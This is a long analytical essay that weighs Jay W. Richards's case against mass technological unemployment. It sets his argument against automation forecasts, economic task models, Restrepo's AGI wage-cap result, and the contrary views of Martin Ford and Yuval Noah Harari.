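# Jay W. Richards's case against mass technological unemployment

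## Jay Richards and the prediction he rejects

Jay W. Richards is an American philosopher who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will destroy a great many jobs but will not leave most people permanently without work. He made this case in *The Human Advantage* (2018), a book for general readers, and has repeated it in articles, talks and interviews. His publisher describes him as an economist, but in an interview with Chelsea Follett of Human Progress he calls himself a philosopher and a "shameless generalist". His doctorate, from Princeton Theological Seminary, is in philosophy and theology. When the book came out, he taught at the business school of the Catholic University of America. By June 2026 he was vice president for social and domestic policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

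Richards rejects a prediction that he says he found in about 25 recent books. As he summarized it in a 2019 talk, which appears in Mind Matters' *AI vs. the Pandemic*, about half of all jobs will disappear within 5 to 20 years, and many of the people who held them will never work again. This outcome is called permanent technological unemployment, lasting joblessness because machines do the work and no new work for people replaces it. Pessimistic authors conclude that the government must pay everyone a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment that people receive whether or not they work. Optimistic authors expect the same job losses but look forward to the leisure.

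Richards mostly disputes the claim that people will "never work again". He comes close to agreeing about the number of jobs at stake. "Half of today's jobs may disappear in the next few decades," he wrote in Mind Matters' *Universal Basic Income?* (2019).

### Where the "half" comes from

The figure goes back to two Oxford researchers. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers they picked 70 occupations about which they felt confident, and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. From a US Labor Department database they took scores for nine traits that machines found hard to match, among them finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical classifier learned how the labels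 varied with the traits and then rated 702 occupations. In outline, it gave each occupation a number *f* for how automatable it looked, and turned that number into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of zero means even odds, and an *f* of about 0.85 means 70 percent, the threshold for "high risk". In tests the classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That is evidence that the labels were consistent with one another, but not that they were correct.

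The 47 percent is the share of the 2010 workforce in jobs that computers might become able to do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne considered only substitution, meaning the tasks that machines take over from workers, and did not forecast which occupations would grow, so no one can infer a net loss of jobs from their estimate, let alone a permanent one. But they also wrote that computers would probably take over the high-risk occupations relatively soon, which invited the stronger reading, and many readers adopted it. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, treats the estimate as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs would probably disappear within 20 years, and faults it for not coming true.

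Other researchers soon produced much lower estimates. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different tasks, so a machine that can do the typical version of a job cannot do everyone's. Allowing for these differences, they estimated that 9 percent of US workers were at high risk, according to the summary in *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021). Seven years after the original study, Frey told the *New Statesman* that he still thought it was the most methodologically solid prediction available.

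*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the 2013 study's risk scores with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. Wages rose in all three groups. Telemarketers, rated 99 percent likely to be automatable, lost half their jobs, while the number of fashion and other models, rated 98 percent, more than doubled. Because the average weights every occupation equally, excluding this one small trade increases the average high-risk decline to about 6 percent, roughly the same as in moderate-risk occupations.

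The comparison covers only 70 occupations over a period that includes a pandemic, and "a decade or two" from 2013 is not over yet. Still, the scores seem to have pointed loosely in the right direction, and the United States has not lost anything close to half its jobs.

### The argument in outline

Richards's reply does not depend on the 47 percent being wrong. As he gives it to Human Progress, it goes roughly like this:

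1. An economy has no fixed amount of work. To assume otherwise is the lump-of-labor fallacy, on which whatever a machine does is lost to people. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers have money left over for other things, and somebody has to supply those.
2. Earlier machines wiped out whole ways of working, farming above all, and lasting mass joblessness did not follow. If the argument from better tools to joblessness were a good one, it would have been good when someone invented the wheel.
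3. Machines are not agents. They have no will, self-consciousness or point of view, so they replace particular ways of doing things and cannot replace human beings.
4. Jobs will therefore change, and many will disappear, but work for people will not run out.

The first two steps are economics and history, and the third is philosophy. If the amount of work can grow, losing half of today's jobs need not leave half the population idle. But machines might do the new work too. If a machine could do every new job as well as a person and more cheaply, demand could grow forever without employers needing to hire anyone. Step 3 is meant to address this possibility.

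Richards appears to accept that his argument depends on people being more than machines. In his 2019 article for Mind Matters, he grants that if man is merely a machine, "then perhaps the fear of machines makes sense", and he describes the quarrel over basic income as largely cover for a philosophical one. This concession is significant because someone who accepts everything he says about farms and tractors, but doubts that a machine must be an agent to replace an employee, has no reason yet to accept his conclusion.

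### Disruption as the real problem

Richards concedes a lot about what machines will do. Any job that can be automated will be, he said in the Mind Matters talk, and he had office number-crunching in mind as well as the assembly line. He told Human Progress that he tries to be extremely optimistic about the technology so as not to make things easy for himself, and is willing to suppose that only automated trucks will be on the highways in ten years. (He also thinks a truck that drives itself 90 percent of the time is far easier to build than one that always does.)

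He also concedes that the pace of change is increasing. The move from farm to factory took about 150 years, whereas whole industries now appear and become obsolete in five or ten. His favourite example is recorded music. Within his lifetime, listeners went from LPs to 8-track tapes, cassettes, CDs, downloads and streaming, and the businesses that made and repaired 8-track machines have vanished. The example vividly shows products being replaced, but it is weaker evidence about workers, because he assumes that whole industries grew up around each format and does not say how many people lost their jobs or where they went next.

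Richards uses "disruption" to mean the fast disappearance of particular jobs, firms and industries, after which people find other work. He calls it "the real challenge of our time" in a passage of the book quoted in the Acton Institute's *Book review, 'The Human Advantage' by Jay W. Richards*, and "the real social problem" in the interview. He says it may be true that there will be more jobs in two years, but that this does not solve the problem of someone who has just lost a job and cannot pay the mortgage. His remedies are mostly things individuals can do: get a broad education, add a technical skill or two, expect five or six different careers, and cultivate virtues such as courage and "creative freedom", the capacity to train and constrain oneself to make something new.

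Rapid change blurs the line between disruption and permanent unemployment, which Richards's case depends on. John Maynard Keynes, whom Frey and Osborne quote, defined technological unemployment as the result of labour-saving discoveries "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Andrew Yang, the presidential candidate whose basic-income plan Richards attacked in 2019, similarly argued that new jobs would come, but not quickly enough or in large enough numbers. Neither man assumes a fixed amount of work. If one wave of job losses arrives before people have recovered from the last, each spell of joblessness can be temporary while total unemployment stays high for decades. Richards himself stresses the pace of change, which makes this possibility harder for him to dismiss.

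### His case against a basic income

Richards thinks forecasts of mass joblessness are often just a way of arguing for a universal basic income (UBI), which he opposes for two main reasons. First, he argues that UBI addresses a problem that will not arise, because the forecast of permanent technological unemployment is false, as it was when a group of scientists sent President Johnson a similar warning in 1964. Second, he argues that UBI pays people not to work, which discourages them from finding the new things to do on which recovery from disruption depends. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* (2026), he writes that a disciplined person might spend an extra $13,000 a year on school or a small business, but that for someone struggling with addiction the money would make idleness more tempting and more harmful.

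A universal payment, unlike means-tested welfare, does not shrink when the recipient takes a job, so "pays people not to work" is not quite accurate. People with more money may still choose to work less, and cash trials can measure that. In the largest recent American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) reports that the first group worked roughly one to two hours a week less than the second. In Finland's trial of 2017 and 2018, the recipients were all unemployed at the start and went on to work slightly more than a comparison group.

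So Richards has the direction right, at least for the United States, but the effect is far short of mass idleness. He could fairly answer that three years of payments are weak evidence about a lifetime of them, or about what happens to work habits when everyone gets the money. His two objections also fit together awkwardly. Discouraging work is a serious harm only if there is work to be had, so the second objection is strongest where the first is already correct, and it adds little against someone who expects the jobs to run out.

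Garreth Bloor, reviewing the book for Econlib, found some sympathy in it for UBI under conditions unlikely to arise. That fits Richards's other writing. In 2019 he made an exception for a UBI that replaced all other entitlements and means-tested welfare. In the 2026 article he says that the plan of the political scientist Charles Murray "may be the best". It would give each person $13,000 a year in place of Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and every means-tested programme. Richards adds that this is very unlikely to happen, because Washington would stack the new payment on top of the old ones. His sympathy is for UBI as a way to make the welfare state cheaper and simpler, not as a living for people whom machines have put out of work.

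### What changed between 2018 and 2026

Richards's book already expected a disruption as profound as the Industrial Revolution, but he has changed his view of AI itself. In the Human Progress interview, where he gives the year as 2022 and Follett mentions the newly released ChatGPT, he calls artificial intelligence "almost all marketing hype" and suggests "statistical algorithms" as a more honest name. He says these systems do only what their designers initially intended. He also guesses that machines will replace some of the work of coders sooner than that of people with social skills. His guess about coders has held up well. Broady and colleagues report that most developers at Spotify no longer need to write their own code. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 percent for people, which casts some doubt on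 his view that social skills are safe.

By the summer of 2026, Richards's tone had changed. In *Technology and the Human Person*, a Heritage policy paper, he and the director of Heritage's technology centre expect AI to be more transformational than computers, the internet and mobile phones combined (Swanson and Richards 2026). They distinguish "deflationists", who think recent advances are overhyped, from "inflationists", who think them revolutionary, and recommend "prudent inflationism", taking the transformation seriously while avoiding the hype. By these definitions, Richards was close to being a deflationist in the interview. They repeat the old joke that AI would cause far less angst if it were called "stochastic statistical modeling".

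Swanson and Richards say that "wrenching changes are likely ahead for many tasks, jobs, firms, and industries", whatever happens to employment overall. They compare this with globalisation, which made the country richer but badly hurt some towns and trades, and they admit that conservatives did a poor job of preparing for it. They ask how to reduce the harm this time but mostly leave the question open.

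The conclusion about work has not changed. In their view, a work-free future on a government income would "almost certainly be dystopian", and they find it more plausible that work will change radically without making people obsolete. They state that judgement in one sentence, without an argument. Richards's own article of the month before repeats the book's argument for it, that people who foresee the end of work conclude there will be no new jobs because they cannot imagine them. He may well be right that they cannot imagine those jobs. But in the same article he says that language models, used skilfully, can now draft legal briefs, debug code and diagnose medical images, and it is no easier to imagine which future jobs those models will be unable to do.

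## The lump-of-labor fallacy and what it rules out

Writing for Human Progress, Richards illustrates the lump-of-labor fallacy with an economy at full employment, where there is just enough work for everyone. A new technology then makes the work of a third of the population obsolete. If the total amount of work were fixed, that third would have nothing to do.

Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* traces the name to David Frederick Schloss, who invented a mock "theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece work. He aimed it at workmen who held back for fear of using up work that others needed. The phrase is older, occurring as "lump o' labour" in an 1843 novel by John Mills, and London dockers had "lump labour", a kind of subcontracting.

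Economists have since used the charge widely, especially against proposals for a shorter working week, and Tom Walker thinks they use it too freely. In a 2007 article, whose abstract EconoSpeak (2014) reprints, he calls the authenticity of the fallacy claim "questionable" and says that explanations of it contradict one another. His complaint matters here because some of the most serious pessimists don't assume a fixed amount of work, so the charge doesn't apply to them.

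### How cheaper goods create work

An example with invented numbers illustrates Richards's mechanism. Suppose a household spends $100 a week, $60 of it on food. Farm machinery halves the cost of growing food, and competition between farmers halves the price too. The household now pays $30 for the same meals and has $30 left over. It spends the money on shoes, schooling or concert tickets, and the people who supply those things hire workers. If competition is weak, farmers keep some of the saving as profit, but they too will spend or invest it.

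The new jobs need not be on farms. The economist Daniel Susskind said in a 2020 talk at the Oxford Martin School that British agriculture produces about five times what it did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers. Output per worker therefore rose about fiftyfold. Demand for food grew too, but not nearly enough to keep all those workers on farms.

Richards's favourite illustration is the American version of this story. By the figures he gives in Mind Matters' *Technology Kills Jobs, Creates New Ones*, 95 of every 100 workers were on farms in 1776, about half were by 1900, and fewer than two are today. Those no longer needed on farms moved into other work, much of it better, though anyone who learned of the decline in advance might have expected more than 90 of every 100 workers to end up idle.

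Richards gives rough shares, 95 percent in one interview and 90 percent in another, but a ten-point error would not damage his argument. He describes them as shares of the population living and working on farms, which is not quite the same as shares of workers. They are at least in the same range as a figure that David George, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses for the same purpose. *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which George writes that mechanization eliminated farm jobs amounting to roughly a third of US employment in the early 20th century, while farm output nearly tripled.

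### The 1964 letter

The warning that Richards attributes to a group of scientists was a letter with a long memorandum, which the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Johnson in March 1964. The signers were a more mixed group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, an auto worker, a union president, a retired brigadier general and two student activists.

The committee believed that computers joined to self-regulating machines, which it called "cybernation", would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. It pointed to unemployment stuck at or above 5.5 percent, and to its estimate that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 on its own. It thought private job creation would probably dry up, and it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It was badly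 wrong about jobs. The memorandum quotes the labour secretary describing an economy of 69 million jobs, and the United States now has more than twice that many.

It is less clear that the committee committed the lump-of-labor fallacy. Its members accepted that the poor would buy many more goods if they could. They worried that because people get their spending money from jobs, those who lose their jobs stop buying, which costs other workers their jobs too. In a footnote, two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, went further and predicted that new openings would appear in conventional work but that machines would fill them instead of people.

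Richards also says the letter was one of the justifications for Johnson's Great Society programmes. The dates make this doubtful. On March 9, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Johnson (1964) proposed a national commission on automation, about two weeks before the date on the committee's letter. The committee praised the spirit of the "recently announced" War on Poverty but said such tactics seemed bound to fall short. The White House replied by listing what the president had already done and promising thoughtful consideration.

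Richards could defend the weaker claim that Johnson worried about automation, since Johnson mentioned lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty" in his message to Congress. But Johnson also assumed that technology would create new industries and jobs, which is closer to Richards's own view than to the committee's.

### Who does the new work?

Theobald and Boggs had raised the possibility that machines might do the new work too, which Richards's economics leaves open. Susskind has developed this objection more fully than anyone, first in his 2020 book *A World Without Work* and then in an April 2026 Gresham College lecture of the same title (Susskind 2026). He agrees with Richards about the past. Machines substitute for workers, but they also complement them by raising demand for the tasks still done by people. For about 300 years the complementing effect has been stronger,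 contrary to what those who feared mass unemployment expected.

He describes three ways machines have complemented people. They make workers more productive, as a satnav does for a taxi driver. They make the economy larger, so people have more to spend. And they change what people buy, which creates occupations nobody had thought of. He says nobody in the 1780s could have predicted that a health service would one day employ more people than there were men working on Britain's farms at the time.

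Better tools, higher demand and new industries help workers only if people remain better placed than machines to do the work. A satnav is no use to a taxi driver once the car drives itself. A richer public may want many more goods, but machines may make them. New industries may appear with machines doing most of the work from the start.

Chess shows how a partnership between people and machines can end. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov took comfort in the idea that a human and a computer together would beat any computer alone. A 2005 online tournament supported this idea. But in 2017 Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and beat the best existing program, and it became hard to see what a human partner could add.

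Some of Susskind's other evidence is weaker. He notes that AT&T, the most valuable American company in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Apple in 2018 had 132,000. But the largest companies don't have to hire the displaced workers, and plenty of other employers did. He also cites research finding that industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only half a percent of US employment. This is more relevant, although old industries can also create new jobs.

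Susskind expects enough work to exist for now and in the medium run, but he worries that people will lack the skills for it, live in the wrong place, or refuse it because it does not fit their idea of themselves. This is close to what Richards calls disruption. Susskind considers a real shortage of work possible later in the century but not inevitable. He claimed in the Oxford talk that no economic law guarantees enough demand for whatever tasks are left for people. That seems right, and Richards's account of falling prices does not establish such a law.

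### The task model

Economists often study this contest with a task model. In the version that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, producing anything requires a range of tasks, and firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. In the simplest case firms spend the same amount on every task, so workers as a group receive a share of income equal to the share of tasks they do:

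wage = (share of tasks done by people) × (output per worker)

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and output per worker is $100,000. The wage is then $60,000. If machines take over six more tasks and nothing else changes, the wage falls to $54,000, which is the displacement effect. But firms automate to save money, and the saving raises output. If output per worker rises to $105,000, the wage rises to $56,700 through the productivity effect. Output per worker would have to exceed about $111,000 for this effect alone to lift the wage above its original level.

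If six new tasks replace old automated ones and people do all six, workers' share returns to 60 percent and the wage rises to $63,000. In this model, workers have prospered over the long run both because new tasks kept appearing and because machines made things cheaper. Richards's history fits the model well. But Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks, and the model does not explain why. If machines did the six new tasks too, the wage would stay at $56,700.

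### A machine that does the new work for $5 an hour

In the farm example, about 98 of the 100 workers now have jobs off the farm. Suppose they earn $30 an hour, and an inventor builds a machine that can do all their jobs and costs $10 an hour to run. The machine is much faster than people at drafting legal documents and somewhat faster at nursing.

| Task | Hours of human work the machine does in one hour | Machine's price for one hour of human work |
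|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | 10 | $1 |
| Nursing | 2 | $5 |

People still have something to offer even though the machine beats them at everything. This follows from comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. When the machine spends an hour nursing, it does the work of two human hours but gives up drafting that would take a person ten hours. A person who does the same nursing gives up only two hours of drafting. As long as there are not enough machines to do everything, it makes sense to leave the drafting to them and the nursing to people, so all 98 can stay employed.

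The cost of using a machine limits what nurses can earn. If a machine does an hour's worth of nursing for $5, no hospital will pay a nurse more than $5 an hour, however much nursing the public wants. The limit rises if machines are scarce. If demand pushed the machine's price up to $60 an hour, an hour's worth of nursing by machine would cost $30, and nurses would keep their old wage. The limit falls again as manufacturers build more machines.

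A wage of $5 would not necessarily make people poor, because the machines would also make many things cheaper, though not everything (land, for example). If people cannot live on $5, or the law forbids employers to pay so little, or the pay is not worth the commute, some of the 98 will stop working. Low pay could then cause permanent technological unemployment even though there is plenty of work to do.

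### Restrepo's result

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this logic leads in the long run. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit and that we reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of human work given enough computing power.

The paper separates "bottleneck" work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from "supplementary" work, without which it can. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and, possibly, academic economics. His main result is that machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

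Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Here Q is the economy's computing power, A is the output from one more unit of it, and H(s) is the number of people with skill *s*. CEU(s), the "compute-equivalent" of a skill, is the computing power needed to replace one person with that skill at the task where doing so takes the most. A worker with that skill earns A × CEU(s). In the example above, replacing a nurse for an hour takes half an hour of machine time, worth $10 an hour, so the nurse earns $5 an hour.

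Ricardo's principle does not remove the cap. If only people did some essential task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew. The task would become more and more valuable until using machines for it was worth the expense.

Restrepo does not predict that people will be out of work. He finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, and that people may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves. His reason, as Fortune (2026) explains it, is that most of what people do for a living is not important enough to be worth replacing. That work pays less than the cap, since otherwise someone would automate it. Because the contribution of human labour stays roughly fixed while computing power grows, workers' share of national income tends towards zero.

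If this happens, Richards will have been right that most people keep working. But he will have missed much of what people fear about automation, because nearly all the income will go to the computers' owners.

It may take a long time to get there. Restrepo estimates the economy's current peak computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But useful work may need far less computing power than a brain has, so the comparison is a poor guide to how long it will take.

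Other economists get different results by changing the assumptions. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity. If there are always enough more complex tasks for people to move into, they will always have work, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. We can reject the lump-of-labor fallacy without knowing which of these cases is true.

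*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies directly to Restrepo. It argues that the bottleneck is checking what machines produce, and concludes that people will be needed to verify the work, decide what it is for and accept liability for it. This is the most promising kind of answer for Richards, because it identifies work that increases as machines do more. But it helps his case only if machines remain worse than people at checking.

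Customers also want a human being to do some kinds of work. Susskind told the interviewer Andy Fitch about diners who felt short-changed when a capsule machine had made their coffee, though in blind tests people struggle to taste the difference. If the customer is paying for the barista, a machine is no substitute, so the cap does not apply. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would survive a good enough alternative, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. I expect some of these preferences to last, but nobody knows whether they could sustain jobs for most of the workforce.

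### How much the past can prove

Richards acknowledges that he "can't prove what the future jobs are going to be" and says this is why he spends so much time on history, going back to the first shovel.

The record of false alarms is long. Susskind found a *New York Times* article about technological unemployment in almost every decade since 1920, and by 1940 the paper was already calling the debate an old argument. George, whose firm has billions invested in AI, calls today's fears the lump-of-labor fallacy "with updated branding". He points out that about a million bookkeepers lost their jobs in the spreadsheet era, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million. An UnHerd review of Susskind's book makes the more careful point that, across the whole economy, the harm to workers from being replaced by machines has never yet outweighed the gains from working with them, and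 that Susskind does not show AI taking over tasks any faster than older machines did.

This history is good evidence that people keep finding new things to want, but much weaker evidence that human workers will be needed to supply them. In every past case, the new machines could not do most of the new jobs, so the workers they displaced could find other work without competing against them.

The economist Wassily Leontief thought horses were the better comparison. They had been central to economic life for millennia, and demand for transport kept growing, but by 1912 New York had more cars than horses. Horses differ greatly from human workers because they cannot learn a new trade, but their long history of steady work did not protect them once a machine could do the same job.

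In Richards's favour, people have also been wrong before when they announced that machines were about to match the abilities of ordinary workers. The 1964 memorandum cites the labour secretary's statement that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. That history is a good reason to ask for strong evidence when someone makes the claim again, but it cannot show that the claim will always be false. To show that, Richards needs his separate argument that machines are not the kind of thing that could replace a person.

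## Whether machines can replace workers: Richards against Ford and Harari

Richards's main opponents here are Martin Ford, a software developer in California, and Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian. Both think machines could one day do so much that many people could no longer sell their labour. Richards criticises Ford in *The Human Advantage* and Harari in a series of podcasts from 2018. He thinks forecasts like theirs mistakenly assume that machines are enough like people to replace them. Neither man appears to have answered him.

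### Ford's machines as workers

Economists have usually treated a machine as a tool that makes a worker more productive. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), Ford says this is ceasing to be true because "machines themselves are turning into workers". A tractor still needs a driver, but a machine that finds and picks ripe strawberries replaces the picker, and if customers want more strawberries, the farmer can buy another machine.

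Ford also explains how machines might learn a trade. In a passage quoted in *Bursting the Optimistic Technology Bubble* (Selinger, 2015), he points out that organisations record nearly everything their staff do, and that a learning algorithm could train on those records. He anticipated fairly well how language models would learn to write and program, which was by training on what people had already written.

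Ford answers the lump-of-labor charge, which he calls the "Luddite fallacy". He accepts that "this time is different" is usually a bad argument about things that depend on human psychology, such as housing bubbles. But he thinks the future of work depends on what the machines can do, which we cannot learn from economic history. He denies that people will stay better or cheaper than machines at whatever new work appears, so he does not assume a fixed amount of work.

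One of Ford's supporting arguments does come close to the fallacy. He says new industries will "rarely, if ever, be highly labor intensive", and points to how few people Google and Facebook employ. The economist Robin Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, replies that old industries could hire more workers instead. Ford also fears that the economy will collapse for lack of customers, since one rich person will not buy thousands of cars. Hanson answers that wage inequality across the world rose for centuries without such a collapse.

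The 2026 edition of Ford's book adds an argument that bears directly on Richards's case. In an excerpt, *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, Ford writes that automation does not require a machine as capable as a human brain, because "virtually all jobs are specialized". Software that can do an accountant's work can replace the accountant even if it cannot cook. One of his examples is a diagnostic system that, according to Microsoft, is up to four times more accurate than human doctors on a particularly challenging diagnosis.

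Specialisation explains how people lose their jobs better than it explains why they cannot find others. A machine that only does accounts leaves the accountant free to take any job that no machine can do yet, and Hanson asked in 2015 why displaced workers would not do that. They would stay unemployed permanently only if machines became able to do each new job about as fast as people could retrain for it.

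Ford begins to give an answer in his new edition. Developers now build specialised tools on top of a few general language models, so they no longer have to start from scratch for each occupation. Slow progress had reassured Hanson. The AI researchers he asked typically said that 20 years of work had brought their subfields 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, which at that rate meant two to four centuries in all. That estimate looks much less plausible now, but his question about where displaced workers would go is still a good one.

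Ford has been careful about dates. According to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a 'rise of the robots'?* (2015), he said only that no job was certain to be safe 50 or more years into the future.

### Harari's useless class

Harari put forward the idea of a "useless class" in *Homo Deus* (2016). Richard Smith, in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, describes a London talk in which Harari presented it as a distant possibility. A small superclass would control the technology, and everyone else, including taxi drivers, chefs and brain surgeons, would have no economic value because machines would do their jobs better. Harari argues that people moved to mental work when industrial machines took over physical work, but that machines are now taking over mental work too. He thinks people may run out of abilities that machines lack, and like Ford, he does not assume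 a fixed amount of work.

Someone at the talk suggested that people without jobs could play football, read poetry and discuss philosophy. Harari answered that people who lose economic power also lose political power, and he doubted that a life of leisure would have enough meaning. Calling these people "useless" therefore implies that they will lose their say in government as well as their jobs, and even that their lives will lose their worth. Harari wonders how they will find meaning "when they are basically meaningless, worthless", in remarks reprinted in Mind Matters' *A Great Reset Historian Muses on What To Do With "Useless" People*.

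Losing political power is a serious worry, but it does not follow automatically from losing work. Mind Matters' *Does Technology Favor Tyranny?* summarises Harari's 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", as arguing that AI will ultimately destroy democracy and favour digital dictatorships. The technology critic Tristan Harris puts the worry more simply in *Fortune* (2026), asking whether the state still needs its people if AI companies produce nearly all of a country's output.

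Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they have mostly stopped working and politicians still seek their votes. But they live in countries where other people work and pay taxes, so their influence is weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

Richards's philosophy is most useful against the claim that people replaced by machines are worthless. If people matter because they are conscious and act for purposes, they matter just as much after a machine has taken their jobs. But mattering in this sense doesn't give employers a reason to hire them.

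Harari still expects large job losses. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he compared AI systems to millions of immigrants who would take people's jobs. His advice in November was milder. According to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), he said nobody could predict the next decade, warned against relying on a narrow skill such as coding, and recommended developing "head, heart, and hands". This advice is close to Richards's own. It also makes Harari's history look too simple, because looking after people never took only muscle power or calculation.

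### Does a worker have to be an agent?

Richards's most basic reply is that machines are not agents. He sees no reason to think better engineering will make them agents, and he told Human Progress that a good enough tractor is not going to become an ox.

Harari takes the opposite view. "AIs are agents, not tools," he said in October 2026, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). At Davos he compared AI to a knife that can decide whether to cut salad or commit murder.

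Harari uses "agent" to mean something that can learn and make decisions by itself, while Richards uses it to mean someone with a point of view who chooses between alternatives for a purpose. They disagree about whether AI can have a will, but their views on whether it can feel are quite close. In the World Economic Forum's recording of the Davos session, Harari says there is "zero evidence", at least for now, that AIs can feel anything, but he still expects them to take jobs.

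He is right that machines can replace workers. A taxi passenger pays to get across town. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). The car does a driver's work whether or not it has an inner life. The same is true of any job in which the employer or customer wants only the result.

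Richards accepts that machines can replace workers in particular jobs, including long-haul trucking, but he argues that they replace "ways in which we do things", not us. "Replace" has two meanings here. Even if nothing ever replaces a truck driver as a person, machines may be able to do every job he can do for less than he needs to live on. Ford's argument depends only on this second kind of replacement.

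Machines' lack of agency protects workers only if the economy will always need some work that only agents can do. Richards thinks it will, and that this work comes from what he calls creative freedom.

### Creative freedom

A pianist who practises for years and can then play what no beginner could is exercising this freedom. In Mind Matters' *Jay Richards: Creative Freedom, Not Robots, Is the Future of Work*, Richards calls this freedom the origin of "new kinds of meaningful information". He expects people to remain at the centre of an information economy because it depends on such information. The conclusion follows only if machines cannot produce new and valuable information themselves.

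A recent result in mathematics is a hard case for him. On November 23, 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that mathematicians compute from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, they are

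determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Efficient shortcuts exist for computing the determinant of larger grids. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson adds that both proofs come with versions for the proof-checking program Lean.

This proof is new information, and it means a great deal to the people who had wanted it for more than 40 years. It also counts against Richards's earlier claim that these systems do only what their designers initially intended. The designers may well have intended the machine to prove theorems, but they cannot have had this proof in mind, because nobody knew it.

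The technology writer George Gilder, who spoke alongside Richards at the launch of the centre that runs Mind Matters, offers one way to limit the damage. He argues that machines beat people at chess and Go because in those games "the map is the territory", meaning that the rules and the pieces are all there is. Mathematics is similar, since a program can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can check in the same way whether a new business is a good idea.

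Gilder's distinction is reasonable, and machines may well be less inventive where success is hard to check. Mind Matters gives medicine as a contrasting case, because diseases do not have to follow rules. Microsoft's diagnostic system suggests that machines can do well in medicine too, although diagnosis is only one part of patient care.

A better defence for Richards is that people still choose the purposes. Mathematicians posed VP ≠ VNP and decided it was worth proving. A machine without aims of its own needs someone to tell it what to do, however capable it is. The notes to the last of the Harari podcasts, Mind Matters' *The End of Human Drama*, similarly fault Harari for underestimating people's ability to be "the true governors of their creations".

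I think this defence is correct, but it protects few jobs. Most employees carry out purposes that an owner, a manager or a customer has chosen. If one person can direct a thousand machines, the economy no longer needs the thousand employees who used to do the work. Customers also choose purposes whenever they buy something, and nobody pays them for it.

The defence would cover far more people if many could start businesses staffed by machines. Richards puts his hopes in entrepreneurs, but he expects them to need "people that are willing to work for them", which is the point in dispute.

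### Moravec's paradox

Richards also argues that much physical work is safe from automation for a more practical reason. Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, is the observation that abstract reasoning has been easier to build into machines than the movement and perception any small child manages. Computers were beating chess champions long before anyone could build a robot housekeeper. Even to pick up a glass, a person estimates its weight beforehand and adjusts their grip by sight and touch.

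The pattern is real, but machines have since become much better at physical tasks. Ford reports that Amazon has more than a million robots in its distribution centres, and that robots in the most advanced centres take varied items off shelves, which until recently required human eyes and hands. A warehouse is an easy place for a robot because the owner can arrange everything to suit the machine.

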